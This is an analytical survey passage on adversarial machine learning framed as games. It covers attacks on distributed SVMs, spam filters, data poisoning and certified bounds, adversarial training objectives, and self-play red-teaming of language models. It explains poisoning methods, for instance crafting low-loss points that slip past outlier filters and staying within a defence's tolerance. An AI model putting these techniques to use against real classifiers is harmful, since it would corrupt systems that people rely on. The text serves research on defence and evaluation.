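Zhang and Zhu tested the algorithm on three datasets: synthetic points drawn from two Gaussian distributions centred on (1, 1) and (3, 3), a standard spam dataset, and MNIST images of the digits 2 and 9. They measured the share of clean test points that the classifiers got wrong, averaged over 20 repetitions with different samples. Neither player's objective uses this error rate.

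In the main comparison, the attacker controlled every node, and the learner had 180 training points and 1,800 test points in total. On the synthetic data, the attack raised the error of a single centralized machine from 8.44% to 41.74%. The table compares this machine with a network of six fully connected nodes.

| Data | Six nodes, no attack | Six nodes, attack | One machine, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
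| Synthetic | 8.44% | 43.59% | 41.74% |
| Spam | 17.28% | 45.71% | 37.09% |
| Digits | 14.99% | 46.34% | 44.32% |

With six nodes that had only two neighbours each, the error under attack was slightly higher, at 44.20% on the synthetic data and 46.85% on the digits. Zhang and Zhu conclude that networks with fewer nodes and more connections are more secure.

Zhang and Zhu's comparison between different numbers of nodes is flawed because the penalty in the simplified formula grows with the number of nodes, relative to the hinge losses. They gave the attacker the same total budget of squared distance in every network and described this as the same ability. But the formula gives each node its own attack vector, so splitting a budget B equally among M nodes gives each a radius of √(B/M), and the radii add up to √(MB). The relative penalty is therefore about 2.4 times as strong with six nodes as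 with one. In the original game, splitting the budget gives the attacker no advantage, because the same shifts are available with the whole budget on one machine.

The attacks were also very large. With three nodes, the attacker could move a synthetic data point by 183 units, although the centres of the two clouds are only 2.8 units apart. Zhang and Zhu justify limiting the attacker by saying that large changes would be easy to detect, but their limit still allows changes large enough to detect easily.

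With such a large radius, the learner's problem has a nearly trivial solution. Suppose each class has 90 training points. Increasing the length of w by one unit can lower the total hinge loss by at most about 90 × 2.8, or 255. In the three-node network, the penalty rises by 548 on the same scale once the weights are above the threshold. The best weights therefore stay at the threshold, which is about 0.0003. Every score is then almost equal to the intercept w₀, and a wide range of intercepts gives the same value of the objective. Depending on the intercept, the error could be anything from about 8% to 50%, so the reported 42.15% depends on where the algorithm happened to stop.

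A second experiment compared two networks of six nodes with the same number of links. In the unbalanced network, one hub was linked to all five other nodes. In the balanced network, four nodes had two neighbours each and the other two had one each. The attacker controlled a single node.

| Synthetic data | Attack on the best-connected node | Attack on a node with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced network | 43.43% | 35.45% |
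| Balanced network | 36.00% | 28.12% |

The spam and digit data showed the same pattern. Zhang and Zhu call these figures equilibrium risks, but the saddle points do not depend on the links, so the differences must come from the algorithm, which either had not converged or had settled on different intercepts. An engineer may still be able to use them to judge how quickly bad parameters spread through a network while it trains.

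The third experiment doubled the training data at the attacked node from 50 points to 100, while two other nodes kept 50 each. On the digits, the error under attack fell from 36.06% to 31.50%. The error without an attack also fell, from 18.50% to 15.67%, so more than half of the improvement came from simply having more data. On the spam data, the error fell from 37.78% to 33.68% under attack but hardly changed without one.

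Other test results matched the predictions from the thresholded penalty. A small attack radius had almost no effect, and a higher attack cost lowered the error. The error rose quickly when an attack began during training and slowly returned to its earlier level after the attack stopped.

None of the tables compares the minimax learner with an ordinary one under the same attack. The rows without an attack show ordinary training on clean data, and the rows with an attack show the minimax algorithm trained against its own attacker. The results therefore show that a strong attacker does a great deal of damage, but not that the minimax method reduces it. The 2018 paper presents its updates as the secure algorithm, but the 2017 paper uses essentially the same updates to describe a support vector machine "under attack", to which it then adds defences.

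Testing both learners against the relaxed problem's saddle-point attack would not distinguish them, because an ordinary learner that trains on the attacked data gets the same weights. A useful test would try several other attacks, including one designed against the ordinary learner, and compare both learners on clean test data.

### The added defences

The four defences in the 2017 paper are outside the minimax problem. One is to choose a well-connected, balanced network. Another is to add training data, which helped more at attacked nodes than at clean ones. In a third, each node ignores neighbours whose parameters differ from its own by more than a tolerance. This protected the clean nodes but cut the attacked node off from correct information, so its error rose. On the spam data, a tolerance of 0.1 worked better than 10, which let misleading parameters through. A tolerance of 0.001 was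 worse than no defence because it blocked useful information too.

The fourth defence rejects an update if a measure of disagreement and change grows by more than a set factor. A factor of 1.5 lowered the error under attack without affecting clean training. A factor of 1 slowed clean training, and a factor of 100 made the error higher than with no defence. The simulated attacker did not adapt to either rule, but an attacker who knew the tolerance or the factor could try to stay just within it.

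Zhang and Zhu also pose a problem in which the learner chooses the network before the attack. They subtract training and communication costs from the objective the learner minimizes, when they should add them. The subtraction rewards the learner for choosing networks with higher costs. As with the choice of a data filter, the learner should also add the attack cost back when comparing networks. Zhang and Zhu consider the problem too hard to solve and rely on their experimental observations instead.

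### Changing labels instead of data

Zhang and Zhu (2020), in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning*, extend the game to an attacker who flips training labels from +1 to −1 or the reverse. Let fₙ be 1 if the attacker flips the label of point n and 0 if it does not. That point's contribution to the hinge losses is

(1 − fₙ) × (loss with the true label) + fₙ × (loss with the flipped label).

The attacker's objective includes a penalty for each flip, and the attacker has a budget at each node. The penalty again depends only on the attack, so merging the objectives is valid. This version doesn't need the theorem of Xu and colleagues because K is already linear in the flips, so it avoids the problems with separable data and with the limit on squared distances.

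For a fixed classifier, the attacker gains most by flipping the labels of the points that the classifier gets right by the widest margin. Flipping the label of a point that scores 0.2 on the correct side raises its loss from 0.8 to 1.2, while flipping the label of a point that scores 3 on the correct side raises its loss from 0 to 4.

Zhang and Zhu apply the minimax theorem while each fₙ must still be 0 or 1. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because the set of possible attacks is not convex. They let fₙ take any value between 0 and 1 only afterwards. The proof works if this change is made first, and each fraction can then be read as the probability of flipping that label. Since K is linear in the flips, its expected value under random flipping equals its value at the fractions.

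If every flip uses the same amount of the budget and the budget allows a whole number of flips, the attacker can produce the required probabilities by choosing at random among allowed sets of flips. The relaxed saddle point is then a mixed equilibrium of the original label game. If some flips use more of the budget than others, a random choice with these probabilities may stay within the budget only on average. The convergence argument for this game's alternating algorithm has the same gap as the argument for altered data, but for a fixed classifier the attacker's problem is a linear program. Replacing that program with its dual turns the minimax problem into a single convex minimization, which a standard solver can handle.

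## When the attacker wants something other than the learner's loss

In Zhang and Zhu's games, the attacker maximizes the learner's objective minus an attack cost. Many attackers want something else. A spammer, for example, wants spam delivered but gains nothing when a filter blocks a legitimate message. Someone who poisons training data usually cares about the trained model's errors, not its fit to the poisoned data.

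If the objectives of such a game fail the separability test, the learner can solve the nonzero-sum game directly, use a zero-sum game to bound the damage, or assume that the attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. Solving the game directly requires the most knowledge of the attacker, and assuming the worst requires the least.

### An attacker with its own payoff

Some games still reduce to a zero-sum problem when the attacker has aims of its own. In the game of Dritsoula and colleagues, for example, the attacker weighs the reward from each attack against a penalty for detection. Apart from the defender's false-alarm cost, one player's loss is the other's gain.

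A classifier can flag any subset of the possible attacks, so there are 2ⁿ classifiers for n attacks. The defender can do equally well with only the n + 1 threshold rules, each of which flags every attack worth at least a certain amount to the attacker.

For example, suppose users can make low, medium or high use of a server. One user in five is an attacker, detection reduces an attacker's payoff by 4, and each false alarm reduces the defender's by 2. The equilibrium is as follows.

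| Use of the server | Reward to an attacker | Share of normal users | Attacker's probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 60% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| High | 5 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The defender flags medium and high use half the time, only high use a quarter of the time, and nothing the rest of the time. The attacker then earns 2 on average at every level of use. Flagging medium use gains the defender 0.2 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.48 from attackers and loses 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.48 on normal users, so the defender does equally well whether or not it flags medium use. The same balance has to hold for high use, so the attacker chooses medium use three times as often as high use, the same ratio as normal users.

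The thresholds apply to the attacker's reward, so the defender has to know what each attack is worth to the attacker. Logistic regression does not need this information and draws a boundary of a fixed shape.

The attacker in this model keeps the reward even when detected. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that this does not fit a spam filter that blocks mail before anyone reads it. If detection cancels both the harm and the reward, the test gives a different answer. If two classifiers differ only in whether they flag one attack, the ratio of their cross differences is the harm the attack does divided by the reward it brings. The game passes only if this ratio is the same for every attack. If a scam does 10 units of harm and earns the spammer 5, while an advertisement does 1 unit of harm and earns 1, the ratios are 2 and 1, so no rescaling merges the objectives.

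### Senders who partly agree with the filter

Brückner and colleagues treat all senders of email, honest and dishonest, as a single player who wants every message delivered. The filter gives a message x the score w·x and blocks the message if the score is positive. With the label y = +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the losses in their logistic version are

- for the learner: log(1 + exp(−y w·x))
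- for the senders: log(1 + exp(w·x)).

The learner also has a regularization penalty, and the senders have a penalty that grows with the squared distance they move each message. Each penalty depends on only one player's choice, so only the losses can make the test fail. On legitimate mail the two losses are identical, because both players want a low score. On spam the learner wants a high score and the senders want a low one, but their losses change at different rates.

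The problem arises even when a message has a single feature. The table compares the filters w = 0 and w = 1. L is the learner's loss, and U is the senders' payoff, the negative of their own loss.

| Message | Feature values compared | Cross difference of L | Cross difference of U | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 and 0 | −0.38 | −0.62 | 0.61 |
| Spam | −1 and 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| Legitimate | 1 and 0 | 0.62 | −0.62 | −1 |

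No positive ratio works for the legitimate message. Even with spam alone, no single ratio works, because the same spam message has two different ratios. Once a spam message scores far below zero, the senders gain almost nothing by lowering the score further, while the learner's loss keeps rising. Weighting some messages more heavily than others does not help, because the ratio for legitimate mail stays negative and the two ratios for the same spam message change by the same factor, so they still differ.

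We could make the game zero-sum by holding legitimate mail fixed and letting spammers maximize the learner's loss on spam, minus the penalty. But the game might then have no equilibrium in single choices, unless the penalty curved enough to offset the convexity of the loss. If the senders instead minimize their own loss, which is convex in the messages, each player has a convex problem, and an equilibrium in single choices exists whenever both sets of choices are convex and compact.

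### Conditions for a single equilibrium

To guarantee a single equilibrium, Brückner and colleagues require convex, twice-differentiable losses and strongly convex penalties, as well as the following.

- At every score, the two losses have the same curvature. The logistic losses above meet this condition for both kinds of mail.
- The penalties are strong enough. In the logistic game with equally weighted messages, it is sufficient that the learner's regularization constant times the senders' penalty constant is at least 1.
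- Either each message has the same weight for both players, or the penalty for changing one message does not depend on changes to the others.

The condition on the penalties is intuitive. If senders can change their mail easily, old mail is a poor guide to future mail, so the learner has to regularize more. Mathematically, the condition limits how strongly the players interact, which depends on the sum of the slopes of their losses. On spam, the slopes have opposite signs and partly cancel, so their sum lies between −1 and 1. On legitimate mail, where the players agree, the slopes have the same sign and their sum can approach 2, so the interaction is strongest there.

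These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Brückner and colleagues ran two different algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. Both reached the same equilibrium even when the product of the constants was too small by a factor of 4. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or headed towards different equilibria.

### Tests on four email collections

The main experiments used collections of between 75,000 and 170,000 messages each, taken from an email provider, public mailing lists, the researchers' own accounts and the TREC 2007 spam collection. The filters trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of each collection.

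One experiment simulated the senders. The table shows the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. A perfect filter scores 1.

| Collection | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
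| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Both filters use logistic regression, and support vector machines gave a similar pattern. On the provider's mail, the Nash filter does 0.033 worse when senders do nothing and 0.013 better when they react, so its average is better only if they react more than about 72% of the time. On the mailing lists, the break-even point is about 14%. The Nash filter has an advantage because the simulated senders follow the same model that produced it.

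A harder test used the real mail that arrived later, divided by date into 20 parts for each of the four collections, so each pair of filters was compared 80 times. The table counts only statistically significant differences. The worst-case filter is a support vector machine trained against the most harmful deletion of up to 25 words from each spam message.

| Filter | Against the ordinary support vector machine | Against the worst-case filter |
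|---|---|---|
| Nash support vector machine | 65 wins, 2 losses | 57 wins, 3 losses |
| Nash logistic regression | 57 wins, 8 losses | 57 wins, 5 losses |
| Worst-case filter | 20 wins, 30 losses | – |

Brückner and colleagues rank the worst-case filter above the ordinary support vector machine, although it lost more of their direct comparisons than it won. The results clearly favour the Nash filters, but they do not show that the nonzero-sum objective is the reason, because the attacks also differed. The worst-case model allows only deletions from spam, while senders in the Nash model can also add words.

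The shared interest in legitimate mail hardly affected the attack. At the logistic equilibrium for the provider's mail, senders added about 23 words to the average spam message and deleted 31, but changed fewer than two words in the average legitimate one, so a model that held legitimate mail fixed would probably lose little.

The Nash filters had their largest advantage on small and medium training samples, but training took up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter. On TREC 2007, which covers only a few months, they were barely better. The senders' penalty constant was hard to estimate because changing it made almost no difference on a held-out sample of slightly newer mail, though it mattered for mail that arrived much later. Brückner and colleagues therefore fixed it at a value that had worked reasonably well.

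### Bounding the damage from poisoned data

In poisoning, the objectives differ more fundamentally. The learner minimizes its loss on all the training data, clean and poisoned, while the attacker wants a high loss on future clean data. That future loss depends only on the finished model, so the attacker's cross differences are all zero. Some of the learner's are nonzero, so no positive ratio can relate the two sets.

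In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines by moving poisoned points in small steps in the direction that raised the loss on test data. Finding the optimal set of poisoned points is generally intractable, because the attacker has to predict how the learner will retrain on every possible set. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) instead bounds the damage with a zero-sum game.

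The learner discards points outside a feasible set F as outliers and trains on the rest. The attacker adds poisoned points equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean data. Deriving the bound takes three steps.

1. With enough data and regularization, the loss on future data is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so adding the losses on the poisoned points can only increase the total.
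3. If the filter removes few important clean points, this total is approximately what the learner minimizes.

The worst loss on future data is therefore at most about

M = max over poisoned sets in F of [min over θ of (loss on clean and poisoned data)/n],

where n is the number of clean points. Both players now have the same objective, with the attacker moving first. Swapping the maximum and the minimum gives an upper bound on M that is easier to compute. Against a fixed model, the attacker would put every poisoned point in the single worst place, so the learner only has to minimize

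average loss on clean data + ε × (largest loss at any point in F).

The algorithm repeatedly finds the worst point for the current model and adjusts the model slightly to fit it. The points it collects form a real attack, and training on them gives a lower bound on M. If the loss is convex, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which shrinks as the number of poisoned points grows.

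### Why this is a bound and not an equivalence

Even the exact value of M would not be the attacker's true payoff, because M includes the loss on the poisoned points. Suppose the learner estimates a single number and its loss is the absolute error. There are 100 clean points at 0, and the attacker can add 10 points anywhere between −5 and 5. The best estimate is the median, which stays at 0 wherever the attacker puts them, so poisoning causes no loss on future data. But if the attacker puts all 10 points at 5, their losses add up to 50, and M is 50/100 = 0.5. The real attacker wants to change the model, but in the zero-sum game it can gain just by adding points that are hard to fit.

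The bound is tight when the learner can fit the poisoned points well, since their losses then add little. This happened with the image datasets MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (pictures of dogs and fish). Steinhardt and colleagues gave the filter the true centre of each class, so the attacker could not manipulate it. Even with 30% poisoned data, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%.

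The bound was much looser on text. The attack on IMDB film reviews raised the error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data, but that error was still far below the upper bound. Part of the gap arises because the bound allows fractional word counts. Real text contains a whole number of each word, and converting fractional attacks into real text weakens them.

The filter also depends on knowing the true class centres. When it estimated them from the poisoned data, an attacker with 30% poisoned data could shift the centres and raise the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%. Estimating the centres this way also makes F depend on the attack, the set of allowed attacks is no longer convex, and the two bounds may not meet. With at most 5% poisoned data, the method could still certify that the damage was small.

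### Stronger attacks and exact certificates

A gap between an attack and a bound can mean that the bound is loose or that the attack is weak. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found attacks that did much more damage to text classifiers. With 3% poisoned data, they raised the error from 12% to 29% on IMDB and from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam collection, whichever of five outlier filters the learner used. These filters removed 5% of each class, while those in the 2017 experiments removed about 30%, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they suggest that weak attacks partly explain the gap on text.

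On MNIST-1-7, where the earlier bound was tight, one of the new attacks had almost no effect when up to 3% of the data was poisoned. At 30%, it raised the error by 7.5 percentage points, while the 2017 method raised it by 39. Without a certificate, therefore, an attack's failure is weak evidence that the learner is safe.

One of the new methods starts from the attacker's real goal. It first finds decoy parameters, which have high test error but low training loss, and then looks for poisoned points that will lead the learner to them. Koh and colleagues can require these points to have a low loss under the decoy parameters, so the attacker doesn't waste effort on points the learner will fail to fit. With this requirement, a defender also cannot rely on discarding the points with the highest losses.

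Koh and colleagues call poisoning a zero-sum game over test error, which accurately describes what the players want. But their learner trains by minimizing a different function, and the attack exploits that difference. Anyone checking a reduction should therefore use the function that training minimizes.

The 2017 bound also requires a convex loss and the original clean data, so it is mainly useful for comparing defences before deployment. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes a sound and complete method for certifying standard training procedures, meaning that it certifies every safe case and no unsafe ones. Such a method avoids the looseness of M, but mixed-integer programs can take exponential time to solve.

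### When a substitute loss breaks the zero-sum form

The players may need different objectives in the computation even when their aims are exactly opposite. In adversarial training, the learner wants few classification errors on altered inputs and the attacker wants many. The error count changes in jumps, so gradient methods cannot use it directly. Programmers usually replace it for both players with the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

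*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) shows that replacing the classification error with cross-entropy suits only the learner. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so the learner can limit the error by minimizing cross-entropy. But an attacker can increase cross-entropy without causing any errors.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two altered images. For the first, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less. For the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first image and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first, even though the model classifies that image correctly and misclassifies the second.

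The proposed attacker instead maximizes the margin by which the best wrong class beats the correct one. A positive margin means an error, so an attacker who finds the largest margin finds an error whenever one exists. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy on the altered inputs. Robey and colleagues call the result a nonzero-sum game because the attacker and learner optimize different functions, but the underlying game over classification errors is still zero-sum. They are therefore making a point about how to compute a solution and do not claim that real attackers have other motives.

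Their algorithm, BETA, runs a separate attack for each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against standard adversarial training, whose accuracy under attack often peaks and then falls as training continues. Under one common attack, the accuracy of standard training fell from 46.7% at its best point to 39.9% at the end, while BETA's fell only from 45.7% to 45.4%. The best versions of the two models were about equally robust, so BETA's advantage was mainly that it did not deteriorate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates the argument, describes BETA's robustness as competitive.

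BETA also works as a test of other models. On nine leading classifiers, its estimates of accuracy under attack were within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack's, a standard combination of four attacks that takes many more steps. Another attack that targets each wrong class matched BETA or did very slightly better. The choice of objective seems to matter more here than the algorithm.

### The price of assuming pure opposition

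Some attackers do not benefit from every error. Someone who tampers with road signs may want a car to read "stop" as "yield" but not care about other mistakes. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) lets the attacker's payoff depend on both the true class and the predicted class. Such a game usually fails the separability test. An error that the attacker wants changes both players' objectives, while one that is useless to the attacker changes only the learner's, so the two cases require different ratios.

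Ehrenberg and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a standard neural network. The ordinary model classified 93.1% of unaltered images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 79.8%. The difference of 13.3 points is the accuracy lost by preparing for attacks when none occur. Measuring the accuracy lost by misjudging an actual attacker would require a comparison under that attacker's own attacks.

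For that comparison, they divided the ten classes into animals and vehicles and considered an attacker who gains only when the model mistakes one group for the other, such as a dog for a truck. They trained a model only against such attacks. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Training | No attack | Attacks between groups | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
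| Against attacks between groups | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |

Knowing the attacker's aim raised accuracy by 6 points under attack and by about 5 on unaltered images. It helped less when the attacker wanted errors within a group, such as mistaking a dog for a cat. Accuracy under attack then rose from 49.6% to 52.5%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly. Errors within a group are easier to cause, and an attacker who wants any error mostly causes those anyway, so the worst-case model already described this attacker fairly accurately.

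The benefit also depends on how precisely the learner knows the target. When the learner knew which wrong class the attacker wanted for each true class, training against those targets raised accuracy by an average of 6 to 10 points over adversarial training. The gains were largest against attackers whose targets were hardest to reach, because adversarial training also trains the model against many easier errors that these attackers do not want.

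### Language models trained against attackers

Researchers have begun to train language models in similar games, in which one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and another learns to respond safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats this as a zero-sum game over a reward that measures both safety and helpfulness. The responding model gets zero reward for a refusal, since a refusal is safe but unhelpful.

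At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's expected reward is at least zero for every prompt. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium payoff cannot be negative. If some prompt gave it a negative expected reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

This argument holds only if the attacker always wants to lower the defender's reward. An attacker with another aim might ignore the most harmful prompt, which could leave the defender with a dangerous weakness at equilibrium. A zero-sum game may therefore be useful in training even if no real user is purely hostile.

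The guarantee also holds only on average over the defender's random answers. If nine out of ten answers to a prompt are good and earn 1, and the tenth is dangerous and earns −5, the average is 0.4, which meets the condition. *MAGIC* (2026) makes this criticism and studies a game in which the defender moves after seeing the prompt. For that game, it proves a stronger guarantee that covers every answer the defender might give at equilibrium.

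*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a nonzero-sum game instead. Its method, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender together by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on comparisons between pairs of answers rather than a separate score for each answer. The paper reports that the defender became more helpful and more resistant to attacks, and that the attacker could find weaknesses in models outside the game. These results support training the two models together, but they do not show that a nonzero-sum objective is better than a zero-sum one, because the rewards and the training method also changed.

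### When the learner does not know what the attacker wants

A good reason to use the worst-case model is that a security strategy does not depend on the attacker's motive. A learner often knows more about what an attacker can do than about what the attacker wants. For example, an email provider may know how many accounts a spammer can open without knowing what the spammer earns from each message.

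For classification, Ehrenberg and colleagues show that adversarial training is equivalent to preparing for the attacker payoffs that would be worst for the learner, among all payoffs that depend on the true class and the predicted class. A learner can therefore use a zero-sum model without believing that the attacker is purely hostile.

The attacker's capabilities alone do not determine which loss the learner should minimize. Koh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news detector to accept everything from one website. If that site publishes 1% of all articles, the attack can succeed completely while raising the average error by no more than one percentage point. A worst-case limit on the average error still holds, but it gives little protection against this attacker. The learner would need a loss that gives more weight to errors on individual websites.

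As a compromise, the learner can prepare for a limited set of plausible attacker aims. The set can be as broad as "any error that confuses an animal with a vehicle", which requires much less knowledge of the attacker than a single payoff function. A larger set protects the learner better if it is wrong about the attacker, but limits its performance if a smaller set would have been enough.

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried to protect a model trained against one exact target per class by sometimes training it against other targets. This reduced the damage when the assumed target was wrong. But against the worst alternative target, the model still did less well than an adversarially trained one, even when all of its training was against randomly chosen targets.

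The figures for animals and vehicles show how confident a learner should be before narrowing the set. The model specialized against errors between the two groups gains 6.0 points over adversarial training if the attacker wants those errors, but loses 12.1 points if the attacker wants any error at all. Under attack, specializing therefore does better on average only if the learner is at least 67% sure of the attacker's aim. The threshold is 62% when the suspected aim is errors within a group. Frequent periods without attacks would lower the first threshold, because the model specialized against errors between groups is also better on unaltered images, but would raise the second.
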